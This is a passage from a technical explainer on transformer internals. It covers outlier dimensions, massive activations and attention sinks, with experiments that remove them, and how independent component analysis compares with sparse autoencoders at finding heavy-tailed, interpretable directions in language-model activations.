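Rescaling also works with an outlier along any direction, not just a coordinate. A large component raises the RMS by the same amount wherever it points, and the next weight matrix can remove it by having no weight along that direction. Per-coordinate gains make an outlier on a coordinate easier to remove, since shrinking one gain has the same effect as shrinking a whole column of weights. But Elhage and colleagues found heavy tails with a single shared gain too, so per-coordinate gains can't fully explain why outliers align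 with coordinates. Rescaling could explain why a large component is useful even if Adam determines its direction.

### The same trick in softmax

An attention head outputs a weighted average of value vectors, $\sum_j p_jv_j$. Softmax weights sum to one, so the head can't lower them all at once, but it can shrink its output by giving most of the weight to a token whose value vector is close to zero.

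Suppose 100 ordinary tokens each have an attention score of 0 and a sink token has a score of 7. Since $e^7\approx1{,}097$, the sink receives $1097/1197\approx92\%$ of the weight and the other tokens share the remaining 8%. Raising the sink's score scales down all their contributions by the same factor, much as a larger $a$ did in RMSNorm. The sink's small value vector limits what the sink itself adds to the output, as the small gain did for the outlier in RMSNorm.

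Luo, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals*, give a bound on how much weight the sink must get. If its value vector has length at most $c_0$, the other value vectors all have a component of at least $c_1$ in some common direction, and the head's output has length at most $\delta<c_1$, then

$$p_{\text{sink}}\ge\frac{c_1-\delta}{c_0+c_1}.$$

With $c_1=1$ and $c_0=\delta=0.1$, the sink must receive at least 82% of the attention. The common direction is a strong assumption because it prevents ordinary value vectors from cancelling out.

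Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, avoids that assumption but uses an artificial task. Each sequence opens with a marker token, and one later token is a trigger. At the trigger, the model must output the average of the tokens after the marker, up to and including the trigger. Everywhere else it must output zero. Ran-Milo proves that any single-layer softmax model with a small enough worst-case error must, with probability as close to 1 as desired, put nearly all its attention on the marker at every non-trigger position.

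The proof works by contradiction. Suppose an ordinary token keeps a fixed share of the attention at a position where the output should be zero. The tokens' contents are random, so their values can't cancel out on every input, and the model must map many ordinary tokens to values near zero. But then it can't compute the tokens' average when the trigger arrives.

ReLU attention, whose weights need not sum to one, solves the task exactly with no attention on the marker. For networks with several layers, the theorem guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink at some position. It also covers only attention weights, so it doesn't show that any activation has to be large.

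Heads in real models seem to switch on and off in this way. Ran-Milo cites one in Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the first token, and one in Llama 2-7B that is active on code but dormant on Wikipedia text. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) provides evidence that softmax plays a role in sinks during ordinary language modelling. Sinks did not emerge in models of up to a billion parameters when they used sigmoid attention, which doesn't normalize the weights.

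### Training models without their outliers

To test whether the outliers are useful, Qiu and colleagues trained 2-billion-parameter models on 120 billion tokens each. They changed one or two components at a time and kept the parameter count fixed.

| Change | Largest activation | Final loss | Difference in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 6,000 | 1.964 | |
| Clip the stream at 10 or at 100 | | diverged | |
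| Clip at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.970 | +0.006 |
| Dynamic Tanh instead of RMSNorm | 73 | 2.216 | +0.252 |
| Gated attention | 2,800 | 1.957 | −0.007 |
| Gated attention, clip at 10 | 10 | 1.960 | +0.003 from gated attention |
| Gated attention and PreAffine | 640 | 1.954 | −0.003 from gated attention |
| Gated attention and GatedNorm | 430 | 1.951 | −0.006 from gated attention |

Clipping caps every entry of the stream at a threshold. The baseline failed to train with a cap of 100, and its loss spiked often with a cap of 1,000. Gated attention multiplies each head's output by a learned, input-dependent factor, which can shrink the output without a sink. With gated attention, training was stable even with a cap of 10, and the result was only 0.003 worse, which may be within the variation between random seeds. The instability therefore came mainly from disrupting attention, and losing the outlier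 dimensions did much less harm.

Dynamic Tanh replaces normalization with a function that treats each coordinate separately, $\gamma\tanh(\alpha x)+\beta$. One coordinate can no longer shrink another, so an outlier has nothing to gain by being large. The largest activation duly fell to 73, but the loss rose by a quarter of a nat. (Qiu and colleagues print the gap as 0.259, which is the distance to the gated-attention model rather than to the baseline.)

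In that comparison, the Dynamic Tanh model converged only at a peak learning rate of 0.0005, while the baseline used 0.0043, so some of the gap may come from slower training rather than directly from the missing rescaling. But gated attention narrowed the gap to 0.084, and adding another gate after each Dynamic Tanh narrowed it to 0.018, each time against an RMSNorm model with comparable gates.

The two methods at the bottom of the table make the strongest case for the rescaling account, because they give the network another way to rescale and the outliers then shrink. PreAffine multiplies each coordinate by a learned constant just before RMSNorm:

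$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(\lambda\odot x).$$

A coordinate can now be modest in the residual stream and large only inside the normalization step. In one model, the outlier moved from the activations into the weights, where one coordinate's $\lambda$ grew to 7.19 while its ordinary gain after RMSNorm fell to 0.06.

GatedNorm goes further. It takes the normalized vector $y$ and multiplies it by a gate computed from $y$ itself:

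$$y'=\sigma\big(W_2\,\mathrm{swish}(W_1y)\big)\odot y,$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function and the two small matrices pass through only about 16 intermediate values. In the 24.6-billion-parameter model, GatedNorm removed the persistent outlier dimension, and the gains no longer had to suppress any coordinate so severely.

Qiu and colleagues also tried a gate that outputs a single number per token. This is close to a direct test of the hypothesis, since an outlier also affects the other coordinates through a single number, their common divisor. The one-number gate reduced the outlier dimensions about as much as the full gate, but it barely improved the loss. GatedNorm's better performance must therefore come partly from its finer control and not from the absence of outliers.

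The benefit was clearer at larger scale. After training on 500 billion tokens, the 24.6-billion-parameter model averaged 54.8 over eleven benchmarks with GatedNorm and 52.7 without it, although the MATH benchmark alone accounts for more than a third of the gain. With weights and activations rounded to 4 bits, the GatedNorm model still scored 53.4, higher than the model without GatedNorm at full precision.

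Outlier dimensions seem to depend on RMSNorm rather than on attention. Consistent with this, GPT-OSS has outlier dimensions but no attention sinks on real tokens. Qwen3-Next has gated attention, weaker sinks and a largest activation of only 38.5, yet its coordinate 1572 is still consistently larger than the others across tokens. Replacing softmax attention with linear attention removed massive activations but not outlier dimensions.

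These experiments don't explain why networks need to rescale, and Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that this question remains open.

### How a massive activation forms

Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced massive activations through models from the Llama and Qwen families. They count attention and feed-forward blocks separately, so Llama 2 7B has 64 blocks. Block 4, which they call a step-up block, adds the extreme values to the residual stream. Block 62, a step-down block, cancels them by adding values of similar size and opposite sign. The blocks in between typically add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller, so the extreme values stay nearly constant through most of the network.

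In Llama 2 7B both are feed-forward blocks with this form:

$$F(h)=W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}h)\odot W_{\text{up}}h\big),\qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z)=\frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

For large positive $z$, $\mathrm{SiLU}(z)$ is almost equal to $z$. If that held for every entry, the block would multiply two linear functions of $h$, and each output coordinate $k$ would be a quadratic form $h^\top S_kh$. In the affected coordinates, a single eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ of $S_k$ dwarfs the rest. Writing $s$ for its unit eigenvector,

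$$F(h)_k\approx\lambda_k(s\cdot h)^2=\lambda_k\,d\cos^2(s,h),$$

because RMSNorm gives $h$ a length of $\sqrt d$. (The paper prints the last expression as $\lambda_k\sqrt d\cos(s,h)$, apparently by mistake.)

Squaring the cosine makes the block highly selective for the direction of $h$. In Llama 2 7B, where $d=4096$, $d\cos^2(s,h)$ averages 1 for a vector in a random direction but reaches 1,024 at a cosine of 0.5. The affected coordinates share nearly the same $s$, which explains why they spike together and in nearly fixed proportions.

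The first token reaches this direction because it can attend only to itself. Its attention weights are all 1, so an attention block applies the same linear map to it in every text, and the early blocks move it towards $s$. In seven models, between 98.4% and 99.9% of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first. Full stops and line breaks can reach it too, because they attend mostly to themselves in early layers.

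Normalization then makes the spike nearly constant. In LLaMA2-7B, the two largest activations on the first token average about 2,557 and −1,507. Leaving out the gains, RMSNorm maps them to about 55 and −32, while a typical entry of 0.2 becomes 0.004. This removes almost everything specific to the token, so its key is nearly the same in every text. A head can learn queries that reliably match that key, which makes the token a convenient attention sink.

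*Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* finds that sinks limit mixing among ordinary tokens, while massive activations limit mixing between those tokens and the sink. After the researchers suppressed massive activations entirely, removing the sink token's value vector was enough to bring the sinks back. This suggests that a massive activation helps partly by keeping the sink's content out of attention's weighted average.

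### A single layer and a single channel

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces massive activations to one early layer, layer 7 in Qwen3-4B. In that layer, the first token's normalized vector is concentrated on the coordinates with the largest gains, so it is unusually large when it enters the feed-forward block, which amplifies it further.

In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) trace massive activations to one coordinate of the feed-forward block's input. In LLaMA-3.2-1B this is coordinate 894, which in one example was 8.8 on the first token and between −0.8 and 1.1 on the others. When they fed the block random heavy-tailed vectors, swapping the largest entry into coordinate 894 produced massive activations, but swapping it into coordinate 0 or 1742 did not. They identified a corresponding coordinate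 in all six models they tested.

They also object to the derivation by Sun, Canziani and colleagues, which treats SiLU as almost the identity function. If that were right, SiLU's input and output vectors should have a cosine similarity and a ratio of lengths both near 1. Of the six models, only LLaMA-2-7B comes close, with values of 0.97 and 0.81. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, for example, they are 0.23 and 0.16.

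This weakens the derivation more than the general claim that the block acts as a quadratic amplifier. Mao and colleagues show that as one input coordinate $x$ grows, the SiLU units with positive weights on it grow in proportion and those with negative weights shut off. The output therefore still approaches $x^2y^*$ for some fixed vector $y^*$, even though many units are shut off in most of these models. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, a single column of $W_{\text{down}}$ supplies almost all of $y^*$.

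Their claim that one coordinate controls the process also needs qualification. When they overwrote coordinate 894 on the first token, that token's average share of attention in the next layer stayed at 0.89 for every value down to −2.5, a range that includes the values ordinary tokens have. The share dropped to 0.46 and the massive activations disappeared only when the value was below about −7.5. Something else about the first token must therefore help produce the sink. A share of 0.46 is not necessarily a strong sink, because evenly spread attention would give the first token 0.29 in a ten-token sentence.

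### Removing spikes and sinks separately

Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Llama-style models on 100 billion tokens to test whether attention sinks need massive activations, as the mechanism might suggest. They counted a head as having a sink if it gave, on average, more than 30% of its attention to some token in the first half of a 64-token sequence.

| Change | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
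|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 10.1 | 46% | 3,818 |
| Extra RMSNorm on each block's output | 9.8 | 45% | 520 |
| The same, with input normalization only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42% | 92 |
| Dynamic Tanh instead of RMSNorm | 10.0 | 61% | 153 |
| Training loss only on positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13% | 38,470 |
| Input-dependent attention gate, one value per channel | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
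| Fixed attention gate, one value per channel | 10.1 | 42% | 1,922 |

Normalizing each block's output stops any one block from writing a huge value, so the spikes shrink while the sinks remain. Training only on later positions removes most of the sinks but makes the spikes ten times larger. Sun, Canziani and colleagues think sinks help heads concentrate on nearby text by discarding the attention that distant tokens would otherwise receive. This is less useful in a model trained only on predictions with a long context.

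These results are evidence against Shi and colleagues' view that sinks result from the collapse of the first token's representation and not from softmax. The Dynamic Tanh model had more sinks than the baseline and almost no spikes. Massive activations seem to be one way sinks form, and sinks form in other ways when massive activations are suppressed.

Spikes also form without the gated feed-forward block. Models with an ordinary GeLU block, a single linear layer or only attention layers all developed them, though the spikes in the last two reached only about 700 because they built up gradually.

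### Are the outliers essential?

Qiu and colleagues call outlier-driven rescaling "essential for transformer training" in their paper's title. Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that spikes and sinks occur together because of the usual architecture, and that either can be suppressed without harming the model. The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Qiu and colleagues' best models have smaller outliers than any of their others with RMSNorm and softmax attention, except those with clipped activations or a different feed-forward activation, so on their own evidence the important thing is the ability to rescale.

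The results for Dynamic Tanh disagree even when both are expressed as perplexity. A loss increase of 0.252 multiplies perplexity by about 1.29, which would raise the baseline of Sun, Canziani and colleagues from 10.1 to 13.0, but they measured 10.0 with Dynamic Tanh.

The most likely reason is the learning rate. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained at 0.0003, about a fourteenth of the rate in Qiu and colleagues' baseline and slightly below the rate at which Dynamic Tanh converged for Qiu and colleagues. Normalization with outliers may mostly help a network tolerate high learning rates. Running Qiu and colleagues' baseline at 0.0005 would test this, but they report no such run. The models also differed in size. In addition, two of the inventors of Dynamic Tanh, Jiachen Zhu and Yann LeCun, worked with Sun and Canziani on the paper where it did well, so that team may have tuned it better.

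The gating results largely reconcile the two papers. Both found that a gate on attention removes or weakens the sinks without hurting performance, which is hard to explain unless the sinks were already doing something like gating. The fixed gate in the table supports this explanation, because it has the same form but can't respond to the input, and it left the sinks almost unchanged.

Experiments by Shi and colleagues also fit this account. In Qwen3-4B, they masked part of the first token's vector before attention in the later layers, starting with the coordinates that had the largest gains. Masking 10% of the vector raised the average score on five benchmarks from 64.4 to 64.9, while masking the whole vector cut it to 37.9. When they fine-tuned the model with the whole vector masked, it scored 62.2. The trained model therefore relies heavily on this token, but fairly brief further training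 removes most of that reliance.

Experiments with gated attention leave open whether networks need outlier dimensions. Sun, Canziani and colleagues recorded only the largest activation and didn't check whether any coordinate was persistently large. In Qiu and colleagues' models, gating attention only halved the largest activation, and the outlier dimensions persisted until the normalization was gated too. Two groups have found several ways to remove massive activations, which is strong evidence that networks can do without them. The evidence on outlier dimensions comes mainly from one group, and the claim that these dimensions help is based on small differences in loss.

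### Useful directions that represent nothing

If this account is right, a direction can have very high kurtosis and be indispensable to a model, yet represent almost nothing about the text. The massive activations in LLaMA2-7B are the clearest case. Like the rare spike in the artificial stream, they should give their coordinates a very high across-token kurtosis, so a search for non-Gaussian directions could easily find them. Deleting them destroys the model, but replacing their values with constants changes nothing. Their presence reveals little more than that a token comes first or is an early full stop or line break.

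The rescaling can still depend on the text. The failure of fixed gates suggests that heads need to reduce their output in some contexts but not in others. But the information about context is in how strongly the other tokens attend to the sink, not in the sink's very large activations.

The case is less clear for outlier dimensions, because their values vary from token to token. If they serve to rescale tokens, their size should reflect how much the network shrinks each token, which could easily correlate with a property of the text, such as whether a common word comes next. The replacement test used on massive activations would help here too. If a model performed equally well with an outlier dimension fixed at its average on every token, the dimension's variation could not matter much, however large its values were.

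## The case that heavy-tailed directions are features

A direction can have heavy tails because it represents something rare, like the sparse feature in the artificial stream. If a model has a direction for legal citations, most tokens will score near zero on it and a few will score very high. On this view, the extreme values mark where the feature is present in the text, so we should be able to find features by looking for heavy tails.

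### Why most directions hide the tails

Suppose each token's vector is a sum of features,

$$x=\sum_j a_j\,g_j,$$

where the unit vector $g_j$ is the direction of feature $j$ and $a_j$ is its strength at that token. Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, use a convenient model of a rare feature. The strength $a_j$ is zero with probability $1-\theta$, and otherwise it is Gaussian with variance $1/\theta$. It then has variance 1 and kurtosis $3/\theta$. For a feature active on 1% of tokens, the kurtosis is 300 and the excess kurtosis $\kappa$ is 297.

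Take $d$ independent features of this kind, all at right angles. The projection onto a unit vector $u$ is $\sum_j (u\cdot g_j)\,a_j$. Fourth cumulants add up over independent terms, and each one scales with the fourth power of its weight, so

$$\text{excess kurtosis along }u=\kappa\sum_j (u\cdot g_j)^4.$$

Along a single feature, the sum is 1 and the excess kurtosis is the full 297. Halfway between two features, it is half that. A random direction mixes in a little of every feature, and its excess kurtosis averages $3\kappa/(d+2)$, or about 0.9 for $d=1000$. This follows from the central limit theorem, since a sum of many small independent contributions looks Gaussian even if none of the contributions do.

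If a model represents more features than it has coordinates, a projection onto one feature also picks up interference from the others. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart et al., 2023) argues that this interference should be roughly Gaussian, so a feature would still stand out by its heavy tail. The interference would make it stand out less, though. With 4,000 of these features along random directions in 1,000 dimensions, the excess kurtosis is about 12 along a feature and 0.2 along a random direction.

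The argument only works for rare features. A yes-or-no feature that is present on a fraction $p$ of tokens has an excess kurtosis of

$$\frac{1}{p(1-p)}-6,$$

which is 95 at 1%, zero at about 21% and −2 at 50%. If a model had a direction for whether a text is prose or code, its tails could easily be no heavier than a Gaussian's.

### Independent component analysis

Researchers developed ICA to unmix signals. An electrode on the scalp records a weighted sum of the activity of many brain areas, to take an example from Hyvärinen (2013), in *Independent component analysis*, and a microphone records a weighted sum of the sounds in a room. The model is

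$$x=As,$$

where the sources $s_i$ are statistically independent and $A$ is an unknown square, invertible matrix. We see only $x$ and want to recover both $A$ and $s$.

This is impossible for Gaussian sources. We can whiten the data, which means rescaling them so that every direction has variance 1 and perpendicular directions are uncorrelated. But whitened data stay white however we rotate them. If the sources are Gaussian, rotation also leaves the distribution unchanged, so we can't determine the right rotation from the data.

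Non-Gaussian sources remove the ambiguity. The main theorem, given by Hyvärinen, is that if the sources are independent and non-Gaussian, the data determine $A$ and $s$ except for the order, sign and scale of the sources. The theorem allows one Gaussian source, because once we have found all the others, only one direction is left for it. With two or more, ICA still returns an answer, but *How Many Separable Sources?* warns that "random statistical fluctuations" then determine how it divides the Gaussian part of the data.

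A small example from Hyvärinen shows what is left to find after whitening. A point falls with equal probability on $(1,0)$, $(-1,0)$, $(0,1)$ or $(0,-1)$. Its two coordinates are uncorrelated but not independent, because if one is 1 the other must be 0. If the axes are turned by 45 degrees, the points become $(\pm0.71,\pm0.71)$ in all four combinations, and the new coordinates are independent. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variance, can't identify this rotation because the variance is the same in every direction. Kurtosis is 2 along the old axes and 1 along the new ones, so it can be used to find the rotation.

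The sources in this example have light tails. ICA can find directions with either heavier or lighter tails than a Gaussian, so if it returns mostly heavy-tailed directions from a language model, their prevalence is a finding about the model.

### FastICA step by step

Aapo Hyvärinen and Erkki Oja published the most popular ICA algorithm, FastICA, in 1997. It begins by subtracting the mean $\mu$ over all tokens. Then it whitens the data. If the covariance matrix is $E\Lambda E^\top$, with the principal axes in the columns of $E$ and the variances along them in the diagonal matrix $\Lambda$, the whitened vector is

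$$z=\Lambda^{-1/2}E^\top(x-\mu).$$

After this step all directions have the same variance and differ only in the shape of their distribution.

What remains is to find unit vectors $w$ for which $w\cdot z$ is far from Gaussian. The excess kurtosis of $w\cdot z$ is $\mathbb E[(w\cdot z)^4]-3$. If $w$ is a maximum among unit vectors, the gradient must point along $w$ itself, since otherwise a small turn would increase the kurtosis. FastICA therefore keeps replacing $w$ with the direction of the gradient until it stops changing:

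$$w\leftarrow \mathbb E\big[(w\cdot z)^3z\big]-3w,\qquad w\leftarrow\frac{w}{\|w\|}.$$

To see why this works so well, let $q_i$ be the weight that $w$ puts on source $i$, and let $\kappa_i$ be that source's excess kurtosis. Working out the expectation, we find that one step changes $q_i$ into

$$\kappa_i\,q_i^3$$

before the rescaling. Cubing favours whichever weight is already the largest. With two equally heavy-tailed sources and starting weights of 0.8 and 0.6, the weights become 0.92 and 0.39, then 0.997 and 0.075, and after the third step the smaller one is about 0.0004. A negative $\kappa_i$ flips the sign but doesn't stop the process, so FastICA can return light-tailed components too, as *A New Basis for Sparse Principal Component Analysis* (2020) also notes. To find many components at once, a parallel version updates all the vectors together and makes them perpendicular again after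 each step.

Because kurtosis is so sensitive to rare events, practical versions often use the function $\log\cosh$ instead. A projection of 100 adds $10^8$ to a sum of fourth powers but only 99.3 to a sum of $\log\cosh$ values. The update becomes

$$w\leftarrow\mathbb E\big[\tanh(w\cdot z)\,z\big]-\mathbb E\big[1-\tanh^2(w\cdot z)\big]\,w.$$

For a given variance, a rarely active variable has a lower average $\log\cosh$ than a Gaussian because it is usually near zero. Liu and Han use $\log\cosh$ as the contrast function to find components and measure their kurtosis afterwards, so the components are not literally the directions with the highest kurtosis.

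### The link to sparse dictionaries

Maximizing kurtosis is closely related to finding a sparse code. Whitening fixes the variance, so a higher kurtosis means a higher fourth moment. For vectors of a given Euclidean length, the sum of the fourth powers of the entries is greatest when only one entry is nonzero. For example, it is 1 for $(1,0,0,0)$ and ¼ for $(½,½,½,½)$.

*Complete Dictionary Learning via $\ell^4$-Norm Maximization over the Orthogonal Group* (2019) turns this into a method. It looks for the orthogonal matrix $B$ that maximizes

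$$\sum_t\sum_i (Bz_t)_i^4,$$

so that each token's vector needs only a few entries in the new basis. Its update also cubes the projections, much as FastICA does.

An SAE has a similar aim but allows many more directions than dimensions. If the residual stream is a sum of rare features, the two methods should find some of the same directions.

### ICA does not favour the coordinates

A method for finding features could favour the stored coordinates, as Adam does. ICA does not. Suppose we replace every activation $x$ with $Qx$, where $Q$ is a rotation. Each principal axis $e$ becomes $Qe$, and the projections onto the principal axes don't change:

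$$(Qe)\cdot(Qx)=e\cdot x.$$

The whitened data are therefore the same as before the rotation, apart from arbitrary signs. The rotation doesn't affect the fixed-point step, so ICA is rotation-equivariant, meaning that the directions it finds are rotated copies of the original ones.

If ICA components lined up with outlier coordinates, the alignment would have to come from the activations, not the method. We can't assume the same for SAEs, because researchers often train them with Adam, as Cunningham and colleagues did.

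Whitening also rescales every direction to the same variance. ICA can therefore show that a direction has heavy tails, but not that its values are large.

### Word embeddings and a weak baseline

ICA had already produced interpretable directions in word embeddings, a simpler representation that gives each word one fixed vector. In *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023) could interpret the axes from their highest-scoring words, and a word typically scored high on only a few axes. "Ferrari", for example, scored high on one axis for cars and another for Italian things.

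More persuasively, they ran ICA separately on embeddings for seven languages, with 50,000 words each, then matched the axes using translations. The same topics kept appearing, such as first names, ships and the sea, and plants. PCA axes matched much less well. Hyvärinen recommends this kind of test because a component that recurs in separate datasets is more likely to be real than one that appears in a single analysis.

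ICA's early results on language model activations were unimpressive. Cunningham and colleagues compared their SAEs with ICA, PCA, random directions and the stored coordinates on Pythia-70M, a small open model. GPT-4 wrote a description of each direction from text that activated it, and GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the direction's activations on other text. The interpretability score was the correlation between predicted and actual activations. SAE features scored far higher in the early layers, although ICA matched them in layer 4.

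Still, ICA did best of the four alternatives. Cunningham and colleagues took this result, along with a weak correlation between kurtosis and interpretability scores, as support for their heavy-tail argument. Liu and Han think the comparison understated ICA's performance because it used a slow, standard implementation that works poorly on language-model activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), leaves open whether ICA is just a simple baseline or a method with a lot of unused potential.

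### Fitting ICA to modern models

Liu and Han's main technical contribution was getting FastICA to converge. They collected one million residual-stream vectors from each layer of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base, using documents of up to 1,024 tokens from the Pile, a large collection of English text and code. They also ran ICA on each model's input embeddings.

Every activation vector was divided by its length before centring and whitening. This "row normalization" stops a few enormous vectors from dominating the fit, and it preserves rotation-equivariance because rotations don't change lengths. But a first token with massive activations still points in an unusual direction after the division, so attention-sink tokens could account for some of the heavy tails.

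Standard FastICA accepts a result only when every component has settled, so a single component that keeps oscillating makes a layer with hundreds of components fail. Liu and Han added a fallback rule that accepts the layer if 95% of the components have settled and marks the rest as unstable. If a layer failed this test too, they halved the number of components and tried again.

Only 2 of GPT-2's 12 layers passed the strict rule on the raw activations. Row normalization raised this to 8, and the fallback rule raised it to 10. Total iterations fell by about a fifth.

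### ICA directions have the heaviest tails

Liu and Han then compared across-token kurtosis for ICA directions, directions from public SAEs, and 32,768 random directions per layer. In all three models, the random directions were close to Gaussian, the SAE directions had clearly heavier tails, and the ICA directions had the heaviest.

ICA's directions were more non-Gaussian than random ones, which is hardly surprising because ICA maximizes non-Gaussianity. It could find some even in pure Gaussian noise, by aligning a direction with a few extreme samples, but this effect is small with a million samples. In GPT-2's 768 dimensions, a whitened noise vector has a length of about $\sqrt{768}$, so a direction pointing straight at one would gain only about $768^2/10^6\approx0.6$ in kurtosis. By comparison, the median excess kurtosis was about 23 among the 50 GPT-2 components that Liu and Han later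 sampled for labelling.

The result for SAEs is more informative. They are trained to reconstruct activations from a few active entries, not to find high kurtosis, but they still learn heavy-tailed directions. We would expect this if the activations contain many rarely active features.

The gap between SAEs and ICA is harder to interpret. For ICA, Liu and Han used the directions that compute a component's score from the activations, but for SAEs they used the decoder directions, which add a feature back into the reconstruction. When features overlap, a decoder direction also picks up interference from other features. In the example with 4,000 features, this interference alone cut a feature's excess kurtosis from 297 to 12, so SAE features may have heavier tails than the comparison suggests.

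### Can people tell what the components mean?

Liu and Han randomly sampled 50 converged components from each model, 150 in all. An expert annotator proposed a label for each component after looking at its highest-scoring tokens. The annotator then wrote prompts that should activate the component and similar prompts that should not, and revised the label until it matched the results.

| Model | High confidence | Medium | Low | Unclear |
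|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 44 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 43 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B Base | 40 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 127 | 8 | 7 | 8 |

One of them is component 368 in layer 10 of GPT-2, which the annotator labelled "gaming language". Its excess kurtosis is 31. These are the openings of its four test prompts, each with the component's score and its rank among all components at the tested token.

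| Start of prompt | Should activate? | Score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Don't fight before dragon unless our jungler has Smite up" | Yes | 21.5 | 1 |
| "Don't leave before dinner unless everyone has arrived" | No | 0.2 | 634 |
| "If the tank does not kite during the second phase" | Yes | 16.4 | 1 |
| "If the manager does not delegate during the busiest part" | No | −0.3 | 471 |

The prompts in each pair have nearly the same grammar, so the component seems to respond to their subject matter. The two gaming prompts share little vocabulary, so it can't be detecting a single word.

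A second expert then checked all 127 high-confidence labels with new pairs of prompts. The evidence supported 121 of them and partly supported the other 6, and 112 scored at least 8 out of 10. Many of the revised labels were narrower. For instance, "Scientific research, citation" became the full stop after a title in a scientific reference list.

These success rates are high, but they are hard to judge because Liu and Han did not put random directions through the same procedure. A random direction also has highest-scoring tokens, and an annotator who can keep revising a label might well find one that fits them. The second expert also saw the original label before testing it, and didn't check any of the components that had been harder to label.

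Liu and Han's data contain a partial substitute for the missing control. Under ICA theory, the split between several nearly Gaussian components is arbitrary, so these components should be about as hard to interpret as random directions. Of the ten sampled components with an excess kurtosis of 1.2 or less, one received a high-confidence label, three were low-confidence and six were unclear. Of the other 140, 126 received high-confidence labels.

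Such a large difference suggests that the annotators could not invent a plausible label for whatever they were shown. But ten components is a small sample, and the annotation tool displayed each component's kurtosis, which may have influenced the annotators' confidence. ICA also did better than random directions on the automated scores from Cunningham and colleagues, although the model was much smaller.

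### Heavier tails go with shorter contexts

According to their labels, 54 of the 150 components respond mainly to particular words and 11 to surface forms such as an initial letter. Others depend on a phrase, a topic or something much earlier in the text.

To measure this, Liu and Han started with a high-scoring token alone and added back the text before it one token at a time, trying stretches of up to 11 tokens. They recorded how much text it took for the component to return to the 15 strongest with its original sign. They averaged the results over each component's strongest examples and called this average its effective receptive field.

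Components with heavier tails tended to need less context. The rank correlation between excess kurtosis and the effective receptive field was between −0.41 and −0.50 in the three models. For example, a GPT-2 component for the word "after" has an excess kurtosis of 298 and needs only the token itself, while a Gemma component for accusations of bad behaviour has an excess kurtosis of 4.3 and needs 4.6 tokens on average. There are exceptions, such as a Gemma component for citation markers that has an excess kurtosis of 94 and needs 7.5 tokens.

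So the directions with the highest kurtosis are mostly detectors for single words. Broader features have milder tails, which fits the simple model, because a topic feature is active across whole passages and therefore on more tokens than a detector for any one word. For example, a finance component in layer 6 of GPT-2 stays active across "bank", "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash" in the same sentence.

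### Are the components useful?

A direction can have a readable label and still carry little information, so Liu and Han ran two tests from SAEBench, a set of benchmarks for SAEs.

Sparse probing tests how well a simple classifier can recognize a property of a text, such as whether a news article is about world affairs, from only a handful of components. Across eight datasets, ICA did about as well as the public SAEs and consistently better than PCA. It also beat ITDA, a less compute-intensive way of building a dictionary. On one layer of Gemma, SAEs with smaller dictionaries did worse than ICA, so ICA's success isn't simply due to having fewer directions to choose from.

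The comparison between ICA and PCA is the most relevant to heavy tails. Both methods describe the same activations with at most one component per dimension, but PCA picks directions by variance and ICA by non-Gaussianity. Non-Gaussianity seems to work better than variance for finding directions that carry information about the text.

The other test, targeted probe perturbation, removes the components most associated with one class of text and measures how much this hurts a classifier for that class compared with classifiers for other classes. ICA was more selective than the SAEs when Liu and Han removed a small or moderate number of components. When they removed many, the SAEs did as well as ICA and sometimes better. Removing 100 components takes away a large part of an ICA basis but a tiny fraction of an SAE dictionary with tens of thousands of entries. Liu and Han caution that this benchmark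 can be sensitive to its settings.

Both tests rely on classifiers trained on the activations. The tests show that the information is there and that an intervention can remove it fairly cleanly. Determining whether the language model itself uses these directions to predict the next token would require measuring how its predictions change after the intervention.

### Overlap with sparse autoencoders

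If the same features underlie both methods, ICA components should resemble SAE features. For each ICA component, Liu and Han found the SAE decoder direction with the highest absolute cosine similarity, which is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Among the components sampled for labelling, the median similarity was about 0.43 in each model. The best matches reached 0.68 to 0.75, and the worst were 0.10 or below.

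A median of 0.43 is only moderate, but well above chance. In GPT-2's 768 dimensions, a random direction's best match among 30,000 others would be about 0.15. Liu and Han also compared activations for nine components, taking the worst, median and best match in each model. On the text where the ICA component was strongest, the matching SAE feature was inactive for the three worst matches and active for the other six.

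Part of the mismatch must come from the number of directions. ICA returns at most $d$ components, so at most 768 for a layer of GPT-2. If the model represents tens of thousands of features there, ICA has to miss most of them or combine several in one component. It also means that $A$ is no longer square, and the theorem guaranteeing that ICA recovers the true sources doesn't apply. Nor are features in text likely to be independent, since courts and legal citations tend to turn up together. (Hyvärinen notes that ICA often works quite well even when the sources are far from independent.)

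A heavy tail therefore can't show that a component is a single feature. In the simple model, an equal blend of two features, each active on 1% of tokens, has an excess kurtosis of about 149, far above that of most components Liu and Han labelled.

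## Is Adam enough to explain the outliers?

Adam's separate scaling of each stored weight is not the whole cause of outliers. Researchers have varied the optimizer, the normalization and the softmax in combination, and found that outliers can persist under an optimizer that treats all directions alike, and that changes to the network can remove them even when Adam is kept.

### OrthoAdam and softmax-1

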